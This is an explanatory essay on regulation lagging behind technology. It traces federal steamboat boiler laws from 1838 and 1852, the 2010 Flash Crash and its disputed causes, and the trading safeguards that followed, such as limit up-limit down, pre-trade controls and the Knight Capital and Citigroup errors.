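# Historical Regulatory Responses to Systems That Outran Their Rulebooks

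## How a system comes to exceed the rules written for it

Legislators write laws with particular equipment and working methods in mind. The equipment then changes, spreads, or is used with other equipment, and it begins to have effects that nobody considered when the law was drafted. Stock exchanges, websites, welfare agencies and aircraft makers have all had this problem with automated systems, but it is much older than computers. A system's rulebook is all the law that applied to it when it went into service: the statutes and regulations, the doctrines that courts would apply in a dispute about it, and any approval procedure it had to pass.

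### Why law arrives late, and what form it takes

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. American steamboats are an early example. The first major boiler explosion came in 1816, and the first federal safety law in 1838. Some lag is normal, and how much is reasonable is a matter of judgement. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, Srivathsan Karanai Margan reserves the term for an unreasonable lag and points out that regulators often wait on purpose. An early rule may fit the mature technology badly, or the technology may fizzle out and need no rule. Waiting stops making sense when the technology changes so much during the months or years of drafting that the rule is out of date on the day it takes effect.

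In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest to control once they are clear. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A council could easily have kept cars out of a town centre in 1910, when nobody saw much reason to. By 1970 the reasons were obvious, but half the town drove to work. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, much of which concerned remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, favour technologies that tolerate error, and keep looking for mistakes while they could still be corrected without great difficulty.

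Governments can also regulate a technology before they understand it. Fressoz recounts in *Political economy of safety standards* that France began imposing technical norms on high-pressure steam engines around 1820, soon after the engines arrived from Britain. France had its Academy of Sciences devise the norms, while Britain left the matter to the entrepreneurs.

A legislature that does act has to decide how precise to make the law. A rule fixes conduct in advance (a speed limit), while a standard leaves judgement for later (drive with reasonable care). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right number beforehand. Standards cost more to follow and enforce, because each driver must guess what a court will call reasonable and the court must then decide. People are more likely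 to obey a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A changing technology makes rules harder to write well, because the number in a rule can reflect only what the drafter knew at the time.

The legislature must also decide when the law applies. An ex ante rule is a requirement to be met before or while a system operates, such as a brake test that a car must pass before it goes on the road. Ex post liability is legal responsibility that follows harm, as when a driver whose neglected brakes fail pays for the injuries. Timing is separate from precision, although the terms make the two easy to confuse. A requirement that applies in advance can be as vague as any standard ("the brakes must be in good order"), and the first American steamboat law contained a vague requirement of this kind.

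### Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1860

Before 1838, federal law treated a steamboat like any other coasting vessel. Its owner needed a licence under a 1793 statute, but the licence set no requirements for the boiler. The statute's only significant purpose was to help the government collect duties, according to Mashaw's (2008) *Administration and “The Democracy”*, a history of American public administration in the Jacksonian period.

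American engineers in the 1820s disagreed about why boilers burst. One theory was that the water inside decomposed into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. Meanwhile, steamboats had become indispensable. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an economic study of explosions on the Mississippi and other western rivers, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) put traffic there at about 50 million person-miles in 1825 and 594 million in 1838. People grew more dependent on the boats as they learned more about the danger, much as Collingridge's dilemma would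 suggest.

Steamboat safety bills failed in Congress in 1824 and 1832. Then in April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and by July Congress had passed an *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. The Act relied heavily on liability after an accident. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a civil suit, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. The Act also required boiler inspections every six months, for which the owner paid the inspector five dollars each time, but the inspector only had to certify that, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use", and the Act set no test for deciding that.

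Almost every part of this worked badly. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, collected complaints from customs officers and others in 1848, and Mashaw summarises them. Boats travelled through many districts, so captains could pick the most lenient inspector on the route, and the inspectors competed for fees. Juries would not convict a man of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Burke's informants also blamed the presumption of negligence for driving responsible owners out of the business. That is hard to reconcile with the finding of Langlois and colleagues that few people sued, partly because so many owners could not pay a judgment.

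The Act's most precise technical rule may have done harm. Congress ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, but by 1848 there was reason to think that opening it by hand could, in some conditions, set off an explosion. A vaguer rule would at least have let a good engineer keep the valve shut.

Congress's amending Act of August 1852 set numerical standards for inspecting passenger steamers. Inspectors had to give every boiler a hydrostatic test once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler splits or leaks under this test instead of exploding. A high-pressure boiler had to withstand one and a half times its working pressure, so one that would run at 80 pounds per square inch had to hold 120. A new boiler of the reference diameter, 42 inches, could run at no more than 110 pounds and needed iron plates at least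 a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparison with that one. Boats also needed pumps that kept the boilers full while the vessel was stationary, which mattered because most explosions happened at or near a dock. Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which the inspectors could revoke.

Congress put the new inspectors on public pay and dropped the presumption of negligence. It also created a board of nine supervising inspectors, chosen for their experience with steam navigation, who met at least once a year to make rules for the other inspectors. The steamboat rules kept changing only because Congress had delegated this power. The board asked repeatedly for amendments to the statute, but as late as 1860 Congress had passed none of them. In the same years the board, on its own authority, rewrote the rules for pilots and barred inspectors from approving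 several kinds of defective life preserver.

The official casualty figures are not very reliable. The supervising inspectors reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after. But the earlier number came from newspapers, and Mashaw notes that newspaper totals in the late 1850s were nearly double the inspectors' totals. Langlois and colleagues used a series that covers only explosions and was corrected against shipping directories. Multiplying its death rates by their traffic estimates gives about 900 deaths in 1848–52 and about 230 in 1853–57, which is still a steep fall.

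It is harder to say how much of the fall the Act caused, because the boats had been getting safer all along. The table averages the yearly rates in the same series and counts 1838 with the years before it, because the Act took effect only that October.

| Years | Federal boiler law | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None | 0.034 | 0.286 |
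| 1839–52 | Act of 1838 | 0.0093 | 0.088 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | 0.0023 | 0.028 |

Explosions fell by roughly three-quarters after each Act, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the weak 1838 Act as much credit as the 1852 Act. Langlois and colleagues therefore ran regressions that control for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1852 Act had a statistically significant effect on both explosions and deaths, but the 1838 Act did not in any of them. They also projected the pre-1852 pattern forward. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate for 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. On these numbers, the 1852 Act brought forward a good deal of safety that better pumps, gauges and boiler iron would have delivered later.

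The study is a first draft with 36 yearly observations, and when its authors moved the supposed date of the law to 1854 or 1856, they still found an effect, though a weaker one. They suspect that federal money for boiler research did more for safety than inspection did. Mashaw knew of their results and still counted the 1852 Act a success. The Act probably helped, but nobody can say how much, and there is no good evidence that the 1838 Act helped at all. Explosions continued. In April 1865, boilers on the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded Mississippi steamer, burst near Memphis, and more than a thousand people died.

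### Four ways past a rulebook

A licence meant for sailing vessels became inadequate for steamboats. Automated systems have exceeded the rules written for them in four main ways, each with a well-known case.

When many systems interact, they can produce behaviour that nobody designed. Rules tend to address one firm or one machine at a time, so every participant may comply while the combined system fails. This was the difficulty in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Inspecting each program in advance, as is done with boilers, would not necessarily have revealed the danger, and it is hard to identify who should be held liable.

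A service can also outgrow the legal category lawmakers put it in. The law treats a business differently depending on whether it counts as a publisher, a bookseller or a telephone company. The category may fit well at first and poorly ten years later, even if no one has broken a rule. The standard example is Section 230, the 1996 American provision that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Services under its protection went on to select and recommend material as well as host it.

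Some laws depend on a human step that their drafters never wrote down. They did not need to require an official to look at the file and notice anything odd, because at the time an official always would. Automation can remove the official without changing the text of the law, as it did in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients.

Finally, a product can change after approval, so the approval may cover something the regulator never examined. Boeing gave a piece of the 737 MAX's flight-control software more power after the regulator's early assessment of it. Steamboats also changed after inspection, because boilers corroded and crews made bad repairs, so Congress had inspectors look at boats between the yearly inspections for defects that had appeared since the last one. This works tolerably for rust, which is slow and visible, but software can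 change overnight, and an inspector who does not know about the change has no reason to check it.

The four can overlap in a single system, and none of them requires sophisticated technology. A boiler does no computing, and Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, dividing a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Robodebt belongs in the same history as the trading programs and the aircraft because its automation replaced the staff who used to check what a person had actually earned before the government demanded money back.

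## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

When share prices collapsed and recovered on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American exchanges already had rules for halting trading, adopted in response to the crash of October 1987. The rules had no effect because the fall was slightly too small and came too late in the day.

### Halts designed after 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. By the middle of the next day, with no common plan, exchanges were halting trading in one share after another, and several options and futures exchanges had stopped all trading. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady recommended that the markets agree in advance on trading halts. In October 1988 the markets adopted the first circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move past a set limit. A 250-point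 fall in the Dow would close the markets for shares, options and share-index futures for an hour, and a 400-point fall would close them for another two hours.

In 1988 those figures meant falls of roughly 12% and 20%. Staff of the two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describe in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) how rising share prices made the limits easier to reach. Prices rose for a decade, and the exchanges' increase of the limits to 350 and 550 points in early 1997 did not keep pace. On 27 October 1997 a 350-point fall, by then only about 4.5%, closed the markets for half an hour. Prices fell again when trading resumed, hit the second limit and ended the session 30 minutes early.

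Regulators and exchanges agreed that a 7% fall had not justified closing the market early. In April 1998 they set new limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, and to avoid another early close they switched off the 10% limit at 2:30 p.m. each day. The same limits applied on 6 May 2010, when the steepest part of the fall began at about 2:41 p.m. The Dow was down almost 10% at its lowest point, but by that hour only a 20% fall would have stopped trading.

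The designers of the market-wide trading halts were thinking of 1987, when prices fell over a whole day and people needed time to find out what was going on. Most of the halts lasted between half an hour and two hours, but the 2010 crash took only about half an hour, including the recovery. The halts were also triggered by falls in the Dow, and no rule stopped trading in a single company's shares on every venue, however far they fell. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share whose price moved too sharply, but other venues carried on trading it.

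The rules also relied on market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the small difference between the two prices. Those with formal obligations had to quote both prices, but neither had to be close to the market price. A market maker that wanted to stop buying could comply with a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

A futures contract fixes a price now for something the parties will deliver or settle later, so a fund that owns shares can sell futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and it trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $56,000 on 6 May 2010. The order book is the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, and its depth is the total quantity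 in those offers. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell thousands of times a day and hold very little for long.

Investors had spent the morning worrying about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. These figures come from the regulators' final report of September 2010, as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

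At 2:32 a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the seller, but Fortune (2010) reported that Reuters had identified it as Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas. The company used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Waddell & Reed had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, but that one was done partly by hand and took five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

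Sellers set targets like this because heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers. But trading volume also includes resales. Suppose that other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm sells 9% of that, or 1,800. Fast traders buy these contracts and resell them to one another, so each contract changes hands five times within the minute, counting the first sale. That adds 9,000 to the volume, so in the next minute the algorithm sells 9% of 29,000, or 2,610. If the pattern repeats, it sells about 2,970 in the minute after that, and its sales level off just below 3,300 a minute, over 80% faster than at the start, although no new investors have arrived. If each contract changed hands twelve times, sales would never level off, because every contract sold would lead to slightly more than one further sale (12 × 9% = 108%).

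High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts sold and built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, accepting whatever buyers would pay. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the same minutes, mostly buying contracts and reselling them, and the E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

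The worst of the crash came just after 2:45. In 15 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their net holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth that morning.

With so few buyers left, small orders moved the price a long way. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), given to a Senate subcommittee by CME Group's executive chairman, describes how several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts in about half a second and the price dropped 12.75 points. Some of these sales came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. One stop order for 150 contracts, along with others it triggered, took the price from 1,062 to 1,059. Another for 150 took it to 1,056, where more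 stop orders were set.

At that point a CME program called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME had originally built it for thin overnight markets. It is triggered when a chain of stop orders would push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes.

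CME credits the pause with ending the slide, and the regulators also treated it as evidence that a pause can work. One episode cannot prove this, since buyers might have come back anyway at such low prices. But many individual shares, which had no such pause covering all their trading venues, kept falling for minutes after the E-mini began to recover.

Many trading firms had programmed their systems to shut down when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others stopped trading. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, sellers' orders could go to venues with even fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent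 at 2:47:54, and some other securities traded at $100,000, because stub quotes were the only bids or offers left.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level. Many came from ordinary investors' stop orders. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening but let smaller losses stand, so someone who had sold at half price got nothing back. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

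### What the fast traders did

High-frequency traders were an obvious suspect, and the E-mini is a good market for studying them because it trades in only one place. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the exchange's audit trail for 3 to 6 May, which shows the accounts on both sides of every trade. Over 15,000 accounts traded in those four days.

Nobody in this market had to register as a market maker, so the researchers classified accounts by how they traded. They used only data from 3 to 5 May, the three days before the crash, so that an account's behaviour during the crash would not affect its label. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of those days, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its daily trading, and its holdings during the day stayed very close to that final position. The researchers called the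 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, including 6 May, when one seller wanted to sell 75,000. The High Frequency Traders stayed below about 4,000 and the Market Makers below 1,500. These intermediaries could absorb an imbalance between buyers and sellers for a few seconds, but they would not hold several billion dollars' worth of futures until calmer investors arrived, and nothing required them to.

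The researchers then tested whether either group had changed its behaviour. For each second, they compared the change in the group's holdings with price changes in that second and the previous 20. While prices were falling, the relationship changed for the Market Makers but was statistically indistinguishable from that of the previous three days for the High Frequency Traders.

Even in normal trading, the High Frequency Traders tended to sell just before the price dropped, whereas a textbook market maker buys as prices fall. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for about 34% of selling at prices that buyers had already posted, but for 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before each downward step. This fits the theory that fast traders trade against slower traders' orders before the slower traders can update them. The pattern was much the same on 6 May. The programs stayed within their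 owners' limits, as they had all week, although there was far more selling to absorb.

The study's data contain only completed trades, so they cannot show who withdrew offers before anyone accepted them, and the authors do not claim that the regressions establish causation. The study is also not independent confirmation of the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of the study and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

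### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff concluded that Waddell & Reed's sale set off the crash in a market that was already unsettled and short of buyers. The day after they published their findings, CME Group called the sale a legitimate hedge and argued that it was small. By CME's figures, the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading. Waddell & Reed accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and it sold more than half its contracts while prices were recovering.

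CME had an interest in defending its market, but the figures are compatible with the regulators' own. They are less damaging to the official account than they look, because they compare the sale with total volume, which fast traders had inflated by passing the same contracts back and forth. A better comparison is with the net sales of investors who were not going to buy back within the day. Between 2:32 and 2:45 those investors sold about 80,000 contracts, including 35,000 sold by Waddell & Reed, while similar investors bought about 50,000. Without Waddell & Reed's sale, purchases by long-term investors would have exceeded their sales, 50,000 contracts to 45,000. The calculation is crude, since some of the buyers may have come in only because the price had dropped, but it suggests that the sale mattered a good deal.

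CME's point about timing is harder to answer. The algorithm sold roughly 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause and roughly 7,000 a minute after it, yet prices rose while it was selling faster. The market could evidently absorb a sale on this scale when buyers were present.

Nanex, a market-data firm, had first suspected that a flood of price quotes had overloaded the exchanges' systems, a theory discussed in Princeton CITP's *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the stock-market "flash crash?"*. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause. Waddell & Reed then gave Nanex its trading records. ai-CIO, a magazine for institutional investors, reported Nanex's finding that the algorithm had sold carefully, stopping whenever prices dropped sharply. Nanex blamed other firms for reselling the contracts in bursts of 2,000 or more. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, replied that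 the sale was "just one domino", but the first to fall.

Part of this argument was about what it means to use up liquidity, the supply of people willing to trade. In 2012 Nanex insisted that the algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have used up any. A co-author of the Kirilenko study answered that a fast trader who accepts such an offer still ends up holding contracts that it will soon want to sell, but admitted that the paper's terminology was confusing. The exchange appears in *Nanex ~ The SEC Redefines Liquidity (when it's convenient)*, a post that a trader called kbit copied to a forum. The co-author had the stronger economic argument, because waiting for a buyer does not produce one who will hold the contracts for long. Nanex may also have been wrong on the facts. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who studied the same sale, found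 that half of the sell orders were offers at a set price and half were orders to sell at whatever price was available.

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, puts more weight on the links between markets. When arbitrage works, a fund selling futures in Chicago can in effect reach buyers of the underlying shares in New York, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares. The paper argues that this arbitrage broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in Chicago. According to an INSEAD Knowledge account of the work, prices for the same share drifted apart between venues just before the crash, and the shares in which this happened first were the first to collapse. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. A breakdown in arbitrage would help explain why the market coped so much better with the second half of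 the sale than with the first.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, on American charges of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing large orders that one intends to cancel. American authorities alleged that on the day of the crash his orders made up well over 20% of all visible offers to sell E-minis, according to JD Supra's *Bridging the Week* (2016). Two weeks after the crash, CME had told the Senate that it had found no sign of improper activity.

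Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016) noted, and a court ordered him to pay over $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them catch other spoofers.

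Sarao at most made a fragile market somewhat worse on 6 May 2010. His false offers to sell could well have frightened off buyers on an afternoon when there were already few, but his admission that he manipulated the market that day does not show that he caused the crash. According to a CFTC release carried by Mondo Visione, he also admitted to successful manipulation on at least 11 other days and to tens of thousands of attempts. None of those other days ended in a similar crash.

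### Why nobody needed to break a rule

Sarao broke the law, but the rules allowed the rest of what happened that afternoon. Waddell & Reed was entitled to hedge its shares, and no rule limited how fast it could sell. Chilton raised the idea of such a limit only after the crash. High-frequency traders in the E-mini had no duty to keep buying. In the share markets, stub quotes satisfied the duty to quote. The New York Stock Exchange followed its own procedure when it slowed trading. Shortly before 2:40, two other exchanges had stopped sending orders to its sister exchange, NYSE Arca, as the rules allowed when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Trading firms that shut down their systems were following their own risk controls, which regulators would normally want them to have.

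Many of these precautions made sense for a single firm but did damage when many firms took them at once. If one firm stops buying because prices look wrong, others take its place. On 6 May, many firms withdrew together, and each withdrawal made prices look worse to the firms still trading.

Kirilenko and colleagues relate the crash to a model that Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang published in 2008. In the model, being ready to trade at every moment costs money, so market makers choose to take on only modest risk. They cannot absorb a large enough burst of selling, so the price has to fall until it attracts other buyers. This can happen without any bad news, and every trader in the model acts sensibly.

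## The trading rules that followed and how they performed

Traders had done most of the damage on 6 May 2010 without breaking any rule, so enforcing the law would not be enough to prevent another crash. Regulators worked on the conditions that had let prices fall so far. The most obvious was that nothing could stop trading in one company's shares on every venue at once.

### Limits on the price of a single share

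The designers of the older market-wide halts had assumed that any dangerous fall would show up in the index. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Every venue had to observe the pause, so sellers could no longer avoid it by sending their orders elsewhere. A year later the SEC extended the rule to other exchange-listed shares.

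Regulators also banned stub quotes. From December 2010, market makers had to quote within a set distance of the best price on any exchange. For large companies' shares, the limit was 8% for most of the day. An offer to buy at one cent no longer met their duty to quote. That duty still covered only a small quantity, typically 100 shares, so the ban removed absurd prices but didn't add many buyers.

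The new pauses began only after a trade at a bad price, so a mistyped order could halt trading in a healthy share. This did happen, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a price band that moves with the market. Exchanges began using it in April 2013.

Two central data processors calculate the price bands under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint agreement that governs the system. They start from a reference price, the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes, and set limits a fixed percentage above and below it. The percentage is 5% for shares in the largest companies, 10% for most others, and higher for shares priced at $3 or less.

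Suppose that trades in a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, which is around what Accenture's shares had been worth before they traded at one cent on 6 May 2010. Nobody can trade more than 5% away from that average, so trades below $38 or above $42 are barred. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $38, and the offers at that price are not all bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause on all venues.

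Because the band follows the price, sudden falls reach the lower limit but slow ones do not. A share falling steadily by 80 cents a minute drops from $40 to $36 in five minutes. If trades are evenly spread, their average price is then $38 and the lower limit is $36.10, so the price has already reached it. If the share falls by 40 cents a minute instead, the price after five minutes is $38, the average is $39 and the limit is $37.05, so trading continues. At that pace, the share could lose a quarter of its value in 25 minutes without a pause.

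Market-wide halts, which the SEC also revised, cover longer slides. Since 2013, the rules have required a 15-minute halt in all trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and another when it falls 13%. Both apply only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any hour ends the day's trading. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the new limits would have stopped trading that afternoon.

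### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in January 2010, a few months before the crash, and adopted it that November. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name and trusting the customers to check them. The rule made the broker responsible and required pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, these must deal with erroneous and duplicate orders and with orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule sets a general standard, that the controls be "reasonably designed", and each firm picks its own numbers. The firm's chief executive certifies compliance every year.

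The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a large broker and market maker, lost control of one of its systems. The program that sent customers' orders to exchanges still contained an old, unused function. A 2005 code change had left this function unable to tell when an order had been filled. According to the SEC's full order, staff installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers in late July 2012 but missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders that reached the eighth server activated the function, which kept buying and selling shares after those orders had been filled.

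The SEC (2013) found that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, to fill 212 customer orders, and traded over 397 million shares. By the time it stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Staff had no written procedure for such an emergency. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse by starting the old function on those servers too.

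Knight had set a position limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Staff received 97 automated emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no check that compared the orders going into the program with the orders coming out. With 212 going in and 4 million coming out, even a crude comparison would have caught the fault almost immediately.

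Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost. The loss nearly destroyed the firm, which needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a much stronger reason to prevent the accident than any fine could. Its staff had reviewed its controls, but mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. They had paid too little attention to what a malfunctioning order program could do, and a bigger penalty would probably not have changed that.

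A firm can also install the required check but set it so loosely that it never blocks anything. *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (Lofchie, 2016) reports that the SEC found Merrill Lynch had set limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". One trading desk allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a company that traded about 79,000 shares a day on average, so a single order could have equalled about 63 days' trading. The SEC blamed Merrill's weak controls for at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, and the firm paid $12.5 million.

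Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 happened under European rules. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the units field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm set to sell it in slices over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

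The trader had seen a pop-up warning that contained 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. Citigroup had no limit that would have rejected the whole basket. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, and BaFin, the German regulator, fined it about €13 million.

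These cases don't show how often pre-trade controls work, because nobody publishes a count of the bad orders that brokers stop. Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of an obviously mistaken order. But each of the three firms had checks that could have prevented the trouble if the firm had set them tighter or connected them properly, and regulators learned of the weaknesses only after the markets had moved.

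### 24 August 2015

Limit up-limit down had its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent American share prices down sharply at the opening. Exchanges imposed 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Most of these products are funds that hold shares or other assets and whose own shares trade on an exchange. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, so the problem was concentrated in a minority that were halted repeatedly.

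Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but to do this they need to know what the holdings are worth. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards against a disorderly opening delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares held by the funds. Arbitrageurs had to guess at their value, and many funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Almost a fifth of exchange-traded funds dropped by 20% or more. Stop orders added to the selling, as in 2010, and one financial adviser found that orders meant to limit clients' losses to 15% had sold at losses of 30%.

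The delayed openings cannot explain all of the price swings. A large fund that held only Nasdaq shares also swung wildly in price, even though those shares opened on schedule.

Some of the halts resulted from the way exchanges calculated the first price band of the day. If a fund did not trade in the opening auction, they used the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. For a fund worth $50 with an opening bid of $30 and an offer of $52, the midpoint was $41. Bands were twice as wide just after the opening, so a typical smaller fund had a 20% band, which in this example ran from $32.80 to $49.20. Nobody could trade the fund at $50, and buyers who tried would set off a pause. The exchanges' analysis, which the SEC cites, found that most halts were in securities that had not traded in the opening auction. Since July 2016, the exchanges have used the previous day's closing price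 in these cases.

*Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which the consultancy Cornerstone Research prepared for the SEC, compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two of them, SPY and VOO, had no pause in the price charts compared and stayed close to the E-mini. The gap between their buying and selling prices widened to about six times normal. The third, IVV, was halted twice and sometimes traded at prices far from the other two. Between the halts, its gap was more than 250 times normal.

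The halts do not explain all of that difference. Trading in IVV must already have been disrupted before the first halt for its price to hit the band. But the gap was widest between the halts, while trading was open, and dealers may well have been reluctant to buy shares that they might be unable to sell minutes later. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory and did not try to separate cause from effect.

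Exchanges had also made matters worse by handling the morning's halts inconsistently, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). They later agreed that no venue would resume trading in a paused security until its main exchange had reopened it.

### Do halts calm a market?

A halt gives people time to check the news, find money and place orders to buy. But a trader who expects one has a reason to sell sooner. If trading halts at a 5% fall and the market is already down 4%, anyone who needs to sell that day is better off selling now, and the extra selling brings the halt closer. Finance researchers call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it formally in 1994.

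The best-known real example comes from China, which introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Prices hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the system, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the system that night. Share prices were already falling, so the halts did not cause the whole decline, but because the limits were only two percentage points apart, sellers had a strong reason to hurry when trading resumed after the first halt.

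In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each time a market-wide halt stopped American trading for 15 minutes. The index did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. A group of exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the episode found no sign of a magnet effect and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The second conclusion is generous, because the index closed below its 7% limit on three of the four days and ended 16 March down 12%.

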